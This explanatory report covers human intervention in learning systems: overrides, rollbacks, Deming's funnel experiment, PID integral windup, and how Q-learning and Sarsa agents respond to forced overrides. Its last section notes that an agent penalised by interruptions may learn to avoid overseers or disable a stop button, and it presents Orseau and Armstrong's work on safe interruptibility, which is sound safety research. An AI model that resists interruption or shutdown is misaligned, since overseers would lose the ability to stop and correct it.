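# Human Intervention in Learning Systems: Effects on Learning Progress and Institutional Trust

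## What counts as human intervention in a learning system

A learning system is software, sometimes attached to a machine, whose future behaviour changes with the data it receives, including data that its own behaviour produces. Examples include a robot that gets better at grasping by practising and a program that forecasts bread sales and retrains on each week's till receipts. Human intervention is any act outside the system's normal operation by which a person changes its behaviour, what it has learned or the data it trains on. People often intervene, for example by overruling a recommendation, taking control of a robot, correcting a bad batch of records, restoring last month's version or pausing training.

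The better-known phrase "human in the loop" is broader. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention, whether people guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase conflates two roles, helping a system learn and checking its decisions, and that a loop built for learning is not designed to provide oversight. They advise asking whether each use of the phrase refers to training or to decision-making.

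That is good advice, but it doesn't give a clear answer for a system that keeps learning while in use. A shop manager who changes an order is checking a decision, but a week later the resulting sales become training data.

### The learning loop

Every learning system repeats four steps: it observes, acts, receives an outcome and updates. In a shop with an ordering model, for example, the model reads past sales, the season and the current promotions on Thursday, and proposes an order of 100 loaves. The manager may change that number before it goes to the warehouse. The till then records what customers buy, and on Sunday night the software retrains the model on data that includes the new week.

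Although the shop is invented, its parts are common. *A Simulation Environment and Reinforcement Learning Method for Waste Reduction* (2022) similarly describes restocking as a manager who has a demand forecast sending item orders to a warehouse. The prototype in *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025) retrains its forecasting models daily or weekly.

The shop's model learns by supervised retraining. A model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In supervised learning, each training example pairs information available beforehand (date, weather, promotion) with the outcome that followed (loaves sold). Training adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions fit the outcomes, and retraining repeats this with newer pairs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) presents this process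 as a circuit in which each new pair can join the dataset for the next model once someone has observed its outcome. The paper uses the term "ML model feedback loop" only where the decision affects which data arrive. The shop has such a loop because the number of loaves ordered limits the sales it can record. Similarly, a lender finds out about repayment only from people who got a loan. A model that forecasts rain has no such loop, however often it is retrained, because the forecast doesn't change the weather.

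Reinforcement learning works differently. Here an agent (the learning program) takes one action after another, and after each it receives a reward, a number that scores how things are going. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Nobody supplies the right answer. The agent has to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, writes as

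$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The agent's actions also decide which situations it meets next, and therefore what it has to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives this as a basic difference from standard supervised learning, which assumes that examples arrive independently from an unchanging source.

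Many reinforcement learners store their experience in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward, the next situation and whether the attempt ended there. The learner trains on entries drawn at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this reduces the correlation between training examples, since consecutive steps are very similar, lets the agent use each experience several times and keeps it practising situations it would otherwise forget. When a human intervenes and the action is stored in the buffer, it keeps shaping the policy until newer entries replace it.

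A learning system usually acts and updates at different speeds. A robot can see that a cup has moved and reach for its new position without any change to its parameters. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes execution from training for this reason. A person who steps in during execution changes what happens at that moment. Whether they also change what the robot learns depends on what the software later does with the record of the episode. Engineers also save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model and its training state that they can return to.

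### Where a person can enter

A person can enter the loop at the action, the data, the parameters or the run as a whole.

| Entry point | Intervention | What the person does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Override | Replaces one output with their own choice | The manager orders 140 loaves instead of 100 |
| Action | Takeover | Keeps control for several steps | The manager orders bread by hand through two weeks of roadworks |
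| Data | Correction | Replaces an action or label and keeps the replacement as training data | An analyst changes a mistyped 1,300 loaves to 130 before Sunday's retraining |
| Parameters | Reset | Returns some or all parameters to fresh random values | The software team discards the model's parameters and trains again from scratch |
| Parameters | Rollback | Restores an earlier saved version | The team brings back the model of three weeks ago |
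| Run | Pause | Stops training or use for a time and keeps the state | The team skips retraining over Christmas and resumes in January |

The same act can fall into two rows. In the robot experiments in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches a robot arm and takes over when it goes wrong. In successful attempts, the stretches under human control become examples for the policy to imitate, and each such takeover is also a correction. The manager's order of 140 loaves is not a correction, because the shop's model trains on sales and the order is never used as an answer to copy. The override still affects the model indirectly by changing how much bread there was to sell, which can contaminate the training data.

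*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) instead classifies human involvement by who holds control. The human holds it in a demonstration, the human and the machine share it in an intervention, and the machine holds it when the human only grades its behaviour. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies by what the human supplies, which may be a reward, an action or a demonstration. These schemes suit someone teaching a robot, but they don't cover an engineer who restores an old checkpoint.

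The law has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decline to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These powers cover the system's actions and whether it keeps running, but the list includes no equivalent power over the training data or parameters, although a change there can affect every later output.

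How broadly to define human intervention is a matter of choice. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proposal to treat the intervention itself as feedback, meaning the agent should learn that needing a human to step in is unacceptable, whatever the human then did. It also cites the view that all of reinforcement learning is a human-in-the-loop procedure, from the design of the problem to deployment. That may well be true, but a definition that broad would not distinguish the manager's override from the decision to build an ordering model at all. This report therefore restricts the term to acts outside normal operation.

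### Performance under help and learning progress

Suppose a robot tries 100 times to push a plug into a socket while an operator watches. It would succeed 50 times on its own. The operator takes over in the other 50 attempts and rescues 40 of them, so together they succeed 90% of the time. The factory's output that day depends on the 90% success rate, but learning progress concerns the 50% that the robot can achieve without help.

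The robot's success rate alone and its success rate with an operator can change by different amounts. Suppose that after a month of training the robot succeeds alone in 70 of 100 attempts and the operator rescues 21 of the 30 failures. The robot's own rate has risen from 50% to 70%, but the pair's rate has risen only from 90% to 91%. If instead the robot learns nothing, but the operator gets quicker and rescues 46 of 50 failures, the pair's rate rises to 96%. Anyone who reads only the supervised record will prefer the second outcome, even though the robot learned nothing. The pair's success rate is $s + (1-s)r$, where $s$ is the robot's success rate alone and $r$ is the share of its failures that the operator rescues.

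Counting the attempts without a takeover in the log doesn't give an accurate estimate of $s$. Ankile and colleagues point out that operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they take over some attempts that would have succeeded anyway, and counting takeovers as failures overstates the failure rate. Ankile and colleagues therefore test each policy in separate sessions without interventions, from starting positions that no policy has trained on.

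In their experiments, operators and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 supervised attempts across three physical tasks. On one of these tasks, seating a rope in two clips, the three policies from the final round each made 50 attempts alone and succeeded 9, 14 and 17 times, or 18% to 34%. The difference is substantial, but it is only a rough measure of how much the operators contributed, because the supervised and solo attempts began from different positions.

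Many robotics groups instead track the intervention rate, the share of attempts in which a human takes over. *ARMADA* (2025) starts from the expectation that this rate should decline as the policy improves, and reports a drop of 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, against 8.8 for an earlier system, Sirius. The expectation is reasonable, but a falling rate doesn't prove that the policy has improved. Gao and colleagues warn that failures may increase even as interventions decrease, and the rate will also fall if an operator stops paying attention. *Recova* (2026) is more convincing because it reports both takeovers and the attempts that the robot's own policy completed. Over four rounds of teaching a robot to draw a mahjong tile, takeovers fell from seven of eight attempts to none of seven, while the policy's completion rate rose from 12.5% to 85.7%. These percentages are rough because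 each round had only seven or eight attempts, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Ad hoc and structured intervention

Most people intervene ad hoc by default. For example, the manager hears about a street fair, types 140 and tells nobody. Structured intervention follows rules set in advance on who may step in, when and how they may do it, what they record, and how the system returns to normal operation. A set of such rules is an intervention protocol.

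The last of those items is easy to forget. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) gives a practical reason for it, which is that a forecaster's override stays fixed while the system's forecast keeps changing. Without a rule for removing overrides, the 140 loaves for the fair can still be on order the week after the fair has left. The retail team described in the paper therefore wrote standard rules for removing overrides, for instance once the system's forecast has reached the forecaster's number, and reapplied them every week. The team also compared the error of the overrides with the error of the system, as the paper recommends.

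Gao and colleagues want the record of a robot's attempt to separate the autonomous, human and resumed stretches, and to include what triggered the takeover, what the policy proposed, what the robot actually did and how the attempt ended. An attempt that a human rescued counts as assisted even if the robot finishes it alone.

This bookkeeping is worthwhile because people don't reliably make things better. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained, and the researchers scored each human action against the one the robot would have taken. The human's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is close to chance. The score assumes perfect actions afterwards, which a stalled robot would not have taken, so it probably understates the benefit of the takeovers somewhat. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot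 Supervision and Intervention* (2026) measured how much ground an exploring robot covered. Intervention generally helped in three of four scenarios, most of all with experienced operators, but some novices reduced the coverage. In the remaining scenario, the robot did better alone.

A shop manager can also make the mistake of reacting to every random dip in sales, which adds error instead of removing it (over-adjustment). When to intervene is a separate research problem, and *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) calls choosing a suitable moment fundamental, especially where safety and reliability matter.

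### Two kinds of trust

Interventions also affect two kinds of trust. Operator trust is the willingness of the person who works with a system to rely on it. The manager who leaves the figure of 100 loaves unchanged shows some operator trust. Institutional trust is the confidence that affected people and the public have in the organisation that runs the system. Customers who find the shelf empty every Saturday may lose this trust without ever learning that a model exists. A person whose benefit claim an agency has refused has far more at stake than these customers.

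Operators' trust and public trust can move in opposite directions. A caseworker who overrides half of a system's recommendations doesn't trust it much, yet the agency can cite those overrides to the public as proof of human oversight. Wilson and colleagues call the dishonest version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". An organisation advertises a human in the loop to make a system look safe, without saying what that human can see or change. They add that people rarely describe those affected by a decision as "in the loop". A survey of either operators or the public is therefore weak evidence of what the other group thinks.

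### Evidence from separate fields

Research on human intervention is spread across several fields. Roboticists study takeovers and corrections, machine-learning researchers study resets and rollbacks, forecasting and operations researchers study overridden orders, and public administration scholars study officials who accept or reject recommendations. They use different terms and measure different things, and a finding from one field may not hold in another.

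Part of the reason is that people learn the outcome at different speeds, and sometimes never learn it. A robot operator sees within a minute whether the plug went in. The shop manager waits a week and then sees sales, which are not quite the same as demand. A lender that turns an applicant down never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The kind of task also matters. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained it in creation tasks. They also tended to lose performance where the AI was better than the human, and to gain it otherwise. Given those results, a habit of overriding a poor forecasting model that served the shop well could start to cost it money once the model improves.

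## Adjusting an industrial process by hand

Factory engineers have studied over-adjustment since the 1920s. A machine with one dial is far simpler than a learning system, so they can calculate how much harm a needless adjustment does and when an adjustment is worth making.

### Common and special causes

In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini trace the modern control chart to a memorandum that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote on 16 May 1924. Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming later named common and special causes. Common causes are part of the process and affect every result, while a special cause is an unusual event that needs attention. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, Shraim gives the example of a commute that averages 20 minutes but takes 18 on a good day and 23 in dense traffic.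 Those differences come from common causes, whereas a closed bridge would be a special cause.

People adjusting a process by hand can over-adjust by reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, which Deming called tampering. They can also mistake a special cause for ordinary variation and do nothing. Guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely, and Shewhart designed the control chart to keep both at a tolerable level.

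For single measurements, the chart has a centre line at the average and a limit on either side, 2.66 times the average difference between consecutive results (about three standard deviations) from the line. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018), student volunteers fired a toy catapult repeatedly without adjusting it. The balls travelled 82.1 inches on average, with limits at 76.5 and 87.6. The 23rd launch reached only 74 inches because of a slip during the launch. The chart gave the students no reason to investigate the other launches individually.

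### The funnel experiment

Deming demonstrated over-adjustment with a funnel, a marble and a target on a sheet of paper. He credited the idea to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. An operator drops the marble through the funnel and marks where it stops after rolling a little in a random direction. Before the next drop, the operator may move the funnel according to one of four rules.

The table lists each rule and its theoretical variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the marble's roll and $k$ is the drop number. The last two columns come from Deming's example of 15 drops, reproduced in the University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment*, which applies the same random rolls to all four rules.

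| Rule | Position of the funnel for the next drop | Variance | Largest miss | Mean squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the target every time | $\sigma^2$ | 5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Moved from its last position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction | $2\sigma^2$ | 10 | 20.7 |
| 3 | As far from the target as the last miss, on the opposite side | $k\sigma^2$ | 16 | 84.7 |
| 4 | Directly over the spot where the last marble stopped | $k\sigma^2$ | 7 | 17.8 |

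To calculate the variances, we measure distance along one line with the target at 0. Let $f_k$ be the funnel's position at drop $k$ and $e_k$ the marble's roll, which averages zero and doesn't depend on earlier rolls. The marble stops at $x_k = f_k + e_k$. Under Rule 1 the funnel stays at 0, so the variance of the result is the variance of the roll, $\sigma^2$.

Under Rule 2 the operator compensates in full for the last miss, so the new position is

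$$f_{k+1} = f_k - x_k = -e_k$$

and the next result is $x_{k+1} = e_{k+1} - e_k$. The variances of independent rolls add up, which gives $2\sigma^2$. The operator has cancelled a roll that was not going to happen again, and has thereby added it to the next result with the opposite sign.

Rule 3 gives $x_{k+1} = e_{k+1} - x_k$. Each drop lands at the reverse of the previous miss plus a new roll, so the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ each time and reaches $k\sigma^2$ at drop $k$. The marble swings from side to side in widening arcs. Rule 4 gives $x_{k+1} = x_k + e_{k+1}$, which has the same variance, but the marble wanders off in a random walk instead of swinging. Deming's 15 drops follow this pattern only loosely because one short run can differ a lot from the theoretical average.

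The Deming Institute's office examples of these rules include changing a company's policy after the latest staff survey and resetting a quota to match current output.

Shraim's students also over-adjusted when he asked them to hit a target of 80 inches and let them change the catapult's settings. The distance between the control limits grew from 11.1 inches to 28.1, then fell to 8.9 when they stopped aiming at a target, held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time. Shraim compares the middle stage to Rule 2, but correcting for the full miss each time would have widened these limits only about 1.7 times, and they widened 2.5 times. The students probably corrected by more than the miss, or added new errors each time they changed a setting. This was a small classroom demonstration, and practice may explain some of the final improvement.

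### Correcting part of each error

A more cautious operator might correct only a fraction $g$ of each miss. The funnel then moves to

$$f_{k+1} = f_k - g x_k = (1-g) f_k - g e_k$$

After many drops, the variance of the funnel's position settles at a value $F$ that no longer changes from one drop to the next, so $F = (1-g)^2 F + g^2\sigma^2$. Solving this gives $F = g\sigma^2/(2-g)$. Adding the variance of the roll itself gives the variance of the result:

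$$\sigma^2 + \frac{g\sigma^2}{2-g} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-g}$$

Correcting a fifth of each miss ($g = 0.2$) raises the variance by 11%, to $1.11\sigma^2$, and correcting all of it ($g = 1$) doubles the variance to $2\sigma^2$, as under Rule 2. If the funnel started in the right place, even a small correction increases the variance slightly. Similarly, a planner who makes small adjustments to a sound sales forecast can make it slightly worse.

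### When the process drifts

Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* draws the usual lesson, which is to leave a stable process alone and improve the apparatus if the results aren't good enough. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that adjustment increases the variance in some situations, but these are uncommon in continuous industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. Georgantzas and Orsini note that he used the funnel to compare control with no control when the process mean drifts.

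To add drift to the calculation, suppose that the target slides a random distance, with variance $q$, after each drop. The operator still corrects a fraction $g$ of each miss. The funnel's distance from the target now gains $q$ at every step as well as the noise from mistaken corrections, and the variance of the result becomes

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{g^2\sigma^2 + q}{g(2-g)}$$

The $g^2\sigma^2$ comes from correcting random rolls, and the $q$ comes from drift that the operator hasn't yet corrected. The table shows the results in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

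| Share of each miss corrected | No drift | Slow drift ($q = 0.04\sigma^2$) | Fast drift ($q = \sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 11.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 3.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.00 |

With slow drift, the best share to correct is about 0.18, which gives a variance of about $1.22\sigma^2$. With fast drift it is about 0.62. If $r = q/\sigma^2$ is the ratio of drift to noise, the best share is

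$$g^* = \frac{\sqrt{r^2 + 4r} - r}{2}$$

The right size of correction therefore depends on this ratio, and neither "leave it alone" nor "fix every error" is good general advice. An operator who never adjusts the funnel does better than one who corrects every miss in full, but only at first. With the slow drift in the table, the variance without correction reaches $2\sigma^2$ after 25 steps and keeps rising.

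Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, show that the best adjustment scheme depends on the type of disturbance, how the process responds and various costs. If every adjustment has a fixed cost, such as that of stopping a machine, it can be cheaper to wait until a running average of recent results passes a limit and then correct the whole estimated error at once.

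### Operators and an algorithm at a polymer plant

In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992) tested these ideas at a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in batches. They agree that automatic adjustment is useless or harmful when successive results are independent. Results at this plant weren't independent, because some material stayed in the reactor between batches and the plant reused its solvents. The target viscosity was 100 units on the plant's own scale, and operators controlled viscosity by adjusting the amount of catalyst, normally 50 gallons.

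In 1988, when skilled operators adjusted the process, the typical deviation from the target (the root mean squared error) was 4.15 units. Vander Wiel and colleagues estimate that it would have been 6.00 if the operators had always added 50 gallons of catalyst, so their adjustments helped. They also estimate that a simple formula would have cut it to 2.96. The plant adopted the formula, and in a 1989 sample the deviation was 3.48, compared with an estimated 8.62 for a fixed amount of catalyst. Both fixed-catalyst estimates depend on the assumption that each extra gallon raises viscosity by 1.5 units.

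The formula kept 80% of the previous catalyst adjustment and subtracted 0.4 gallons for each unit the last batch was above target. Each gallon changed viscosity by 1.5 units, so this offset about 60% of the last miss. Such a large correction makes sense for this plant because, in one set of data, the underlying viscosity wandered by about 2.3 units per batch, while measurement and similar one-off errors added 1.2 units.

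A person can also correct by much more than they intend. The plant's rule of thumb was that a gallon adds 0.75 units, half the later estimate. An operator who used it to cancel a whole miss would have added twice the catalyst needed, equivalent to $g = 2$. At that value the funnel's variance has no upper limit. The plant had partly avoided this danger by using a control chart under which operators changed the catalyst one gallon at a time.

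The formula's automatic corrections could also hide a fault. If the process shifted permanently, the formula cancelled about three quarters of the shift and left the rest visible. Vander Wiel and colleagues therefore added a second chart, which accumulated small deviations until they became noticeable. The plant's staff used it to find a faulty catalyst valve and a heat transfer problem. The engineers had left out an integral term, the usual way to cancel a lasting shift completely, partly because they wanted to find such shifts and remove their causes.

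### Manual mode and integral windup

Most industrial controllers have an integral term, which can cause trouble when a person takes over. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used a method called PID. A PID controller compares a measurement, such as the temperature of a tank, with a desired value called the set point. The difference is the error. Its output, such as the opening of a steam valve, is the sum of three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing.

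A sensor, a controller and a valve form a control loop. The controller sets the valve in automatic mode, and the operator sets it in manual mode. Switching a loop to manual is routine, but bypassing a safety function normally requires a permit, and redesigning the loop requires a formal review called management of change.

An ordinary PID controller isn't a learning system, since data don't change its settings. But its integral term carries the past forward, and in fact works like the funnel operator who corrects a fraction of each miss from the last position. This makes it possible for a period of human control to affect what the controller does later, through a problem called integral windup:

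1. The operator switches to manual and holds the valve at 40% while the tank is 5 degrees below its set point. The controller's computed output is also 40% at this moment.
2. A badly designed controller keeps adding up the error. With an integral gain of 0.1 per minute, the integral term grows by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ units each minute.
3. After 20 minutes it has grown by 10 units. None of this has reached the valve, so it has done nothing to reduce the error.
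4. The operator returns control, and the valve jumps from 40% to 50%.
5. The tank overheats. The integral term shrinks only while the temperature is above the set point, so working off 10 units takes, for example, 10 minutes at 10 degrees too hot.

The same thing happens without human involvement when a valve is fully open and the controller's computed output keeps rising. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, attributes both cases to the integral term, which is unstable whenever its output can't influence the error. Engineers call the remedy anti-windup when the valve has reached its limit, and bumpless transfer when a person hands control back.

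Both remedies feed the valve's actual setting back to the controller. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on PID controllers, gives an update for the integral term $I$ that is equivalent to

$$I_{\text{new}} = I_{\text{old}} + k_i h e + \frac{h}{T_t}(u - v)$$

where $k_i$ is the integral gain, $h$ is the time between updates, $e$ is the error, $v$ is the output that the controller computed and $u$ is the output that the valve actually received. $T_t$ sets how quickly the controller closes the gap between them. The chapter uses this for a valve at its limit, but it also works in manual mode if $u$ is the operator's setting.

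In the example, let $T_t$ be one minute. The error still raises the integral term by 0.5 units per minute, but the last term lowers it once the computed output exceeds the operator's 40%. The two effects balance when the computed output is 0.5 units above the operator's value, so the valve moves by 0.5 units instead of 10 when the operator returns control.

Some controllers remove even this small jump. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that the company's controllers continuously calculate the integral term that would reproduce the operator's setting. If the proportional term contributes 10 units and the operator has chosen 40%, the integral term becomes 30. The controller then starts from 40%. If that was a poor choice, the controller still has to correct it, but gradually, at its normal pace.

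### Why operators stay in manual

In many plants, operators never return some control loops to automatic control. In an article from the International Society of Automation (ISA), an executive whose company had run projects at hundreds of production facilities puts the share of loops in manual mode at 30%. According to the article, a British government programme found in 2001 that these loops were a major source of operating losses. The 30% figure is old and probably not representative, because plants that hire an outside company to examine their controllers may well have more trouble with them than other plants do.

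Chemical Processing's *Poll Results* (2019) provides some more recent evidence. Asked how much their site regularly depended on operators to control processes manually, 25.6% of readers answered "high" or "very high" and another 30.6% "moderate". Almost a quarter said the question didn't apply to them. The poll measures readers' impressions and can't be converted into the share of control loops run manually, but it suggests that manual control was still common in 2019.

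The explanations for manual operation come mostly from companies that sell equipment or software, so they deserve some caution. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* cites insufficient training, since manual operation can seem safer to someone who doesn't understand the automatic system. Zero Instrument's *Realistic Considerations for Avoiding Automatic Control* cites faulty switching between modes and poor tuning, which makes the process oscillate. If the process lurches every time an operator turns on automatic control, the operator learns to leave it off, and the habit can last for years even where management requires automation. This seems plausible, and if so, missing code for bumpless transfer between modes can do a plant much more harm by discouraging automatic control than by causing a few jumps in temperature.

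Operators who do leave the loop in automatic face another difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use, and they are bad at watching for rare events. They also need time to work out the state of a process they haven't been controlling. Operators tend to have to take over in an emergency when the process is behaving unusually, so they need more skill than before automation but have had less practice.

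Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The General Electric engineers built their second chart to catch shifts in the process that their formula would have partly hidden. To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every work shift or, if that wasn't possible, training them on simulators. Her paper reasons from earlier research on operators and doesn't measure how fast their skills decline, but the argument is hard to dismiss. It also implies that a low rate of intervention has a drawback, because operators get less practice.

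### What carries over to machine learning

The trade-off between noise and drift carries over well. During training, a number called the learning rate or step size, $\eta$, sets how far the parameters move in response to each new piece of data. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) analyses a learner with a constant step size whose best parameters keep moving, and finds that its long-run squared error is at most

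$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \left(\frac{\Delta}{\mu\eta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $\Delta$ limits how far the best parameters move per step, and $\mu$ describes how sharply the learner's loss rises away from them. A larger step increases the first term and reduces the second, so no step size removes all the error. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives a similar bound for a related problem. When its constant $\kappa$ equals 1, the noise term is proportional to $\eta/(2-\eta)$, just as the funnel's noise term is proportional to $g/(2-g)$.

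The drift terms differ from the funnel's because these bounds also allow for steady movement in one direction. If the target moves a distance $\delta$ the same way after every drop, a funnel operator who corrects a fraction $g$ of each error eventually lags by $\delta/g$, and the square of that lag has the same form as the second term above. The bread shop faces this choice when it decides how much history to use for retraining. A model trained only on the past month will adjust quickly to a new housing estate, but it will also overreact to one rainy weekend.

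The remedy for windup also suggests that a system should record what a person did while the system was not in control. If a robot's software stores the action it proposed during a takeover instead of the one the operator carried out, it will link the outcome to the wrong action.

But the comparison has limits. A PID controller has three gains and one integral term, so an engineer can calculate exactly which integral value will make its output match the operator's. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and many different changes to them would produce the same corrected output, but each could also affect what the network does in other situations. The two bounds above avoid this difficulty by assuming that there is a single best answer at each moment and that the learner's steps bring it closer to that answer on average. These assumptions may not hold when someone trains a neural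 network.

A controller also has a known target and a sensor that measures the error within seconds or minutes. The shop manager sees sales but not demand, and for a robot folding a shirt, there may be no numerical measure of the error. In such cases, nobody can use the ratio of drift to noise to calculate the best share of an error to correct, so researchers must determine by experiment how much a human should intervene.

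## Overriding an agent's actions while it learns

When a person overrides a reinforcement learning agent's action, the agent still receives a reward and trains on the result. If overrides reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid the places where people step in, or to disable the stop button, instead of learning the task. It may also learn to seek overrides if they increase its reward. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on what the software records as the agent's action.

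### Q-learning and Sarsa

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ (its state) and then carries on. Tabular methods store one such number for every pair of state and action. After each step, a tabular method called Q-learning updates the number for the latest pair:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

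Another method, Sarsa, changes only the last term:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the quantity in brackets, and $\gamma$ is again the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses $\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$, the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, the value of the action that actually comes next.

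Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including any overrides.

### Two routes

Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. Route B gives a reward of 7. Route A gives no reward at first and leads to a midpoint, where going forward gives a reward of 10 and turning back gives 2. At the midpoint, a person forces the robot to turn back half the time. For simplicity, we set $\gamma = 1$ and ignore the robot's occasional random moves.

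Both algorithms learn that going forward is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2, but they value Route A differently. If the current estimate for A is 10, the learning rate is 0.1 and the person has just forced a turn, Sarsa lowers its estimate to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$. Q-learning keeps its estimate at 10, because going forward is still the best action at the midpoint. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate approaches $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. That is less than 7, so the Sarsa robot switches to B, while the Q-learning robot keeps choosing A.

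Now suppose the software logs the action the robot selected instead of the one it executed. After a forced turn, the log pairs "forward" with a reward of 2. The estimate for going forward falls to 6, the average of 10 and 2, and Q-learning passes this lower estimate back to Route A.

| Action in the log | Algorithm | Forward | Back | Route A | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | Q-learning | 10 | 2 | 10 | A |
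| Executed | Sarsa | 10 | 2 | 6 | B |
| Intended | Q-learning | 6 | 2 | 6 | B |

The better choice depends on whether the overrides continue. While they do, A yields an average reward of only 6, so the Q-learning robot gets 1 less per trip than it could. If the person supervises only during training, A will yield 10 afterwards, and the Sarsa robot will have learned the wrong route. It can recover, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it needs three uninterrupted trips along A to raise its estimate above 7. If it tries A at random once in 20 trips, that takes about 60 trips.

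In this example the robot has no reason to seek an override, because it could already make the forced turn itself. It would have a reason if the override brought something it couldn't get alone, such as a reward for shutting down. A robot that hasn't yet learned to get past the midpoint might also come to rely on the person.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

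They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and not as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ is the one a person imposes, the agent actually follows

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The function $I(s)$ indicates whether someone calls for an interruption in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the probability that the agent obeys the call. In the two-route example, $I$ is 1 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere, $\theta$ is 0.5, and $\pi^{INT}$ turns the robot back.

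A policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, some schedule raises $\theta$ towards 1 while still letting the agent learn the task. More exactly, as training continues, the value of the learned policy must approach that of the best possible policy, where both values are measured from the situations the interrupted agent reaches and assume no further interruptions.

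Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa doesn't. To meet it, Sarsa only needs to replace $a_{t+1}$ in its update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a person has imposed another. In the two-route example, this "Safe Sarsa" would again value A at 10. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

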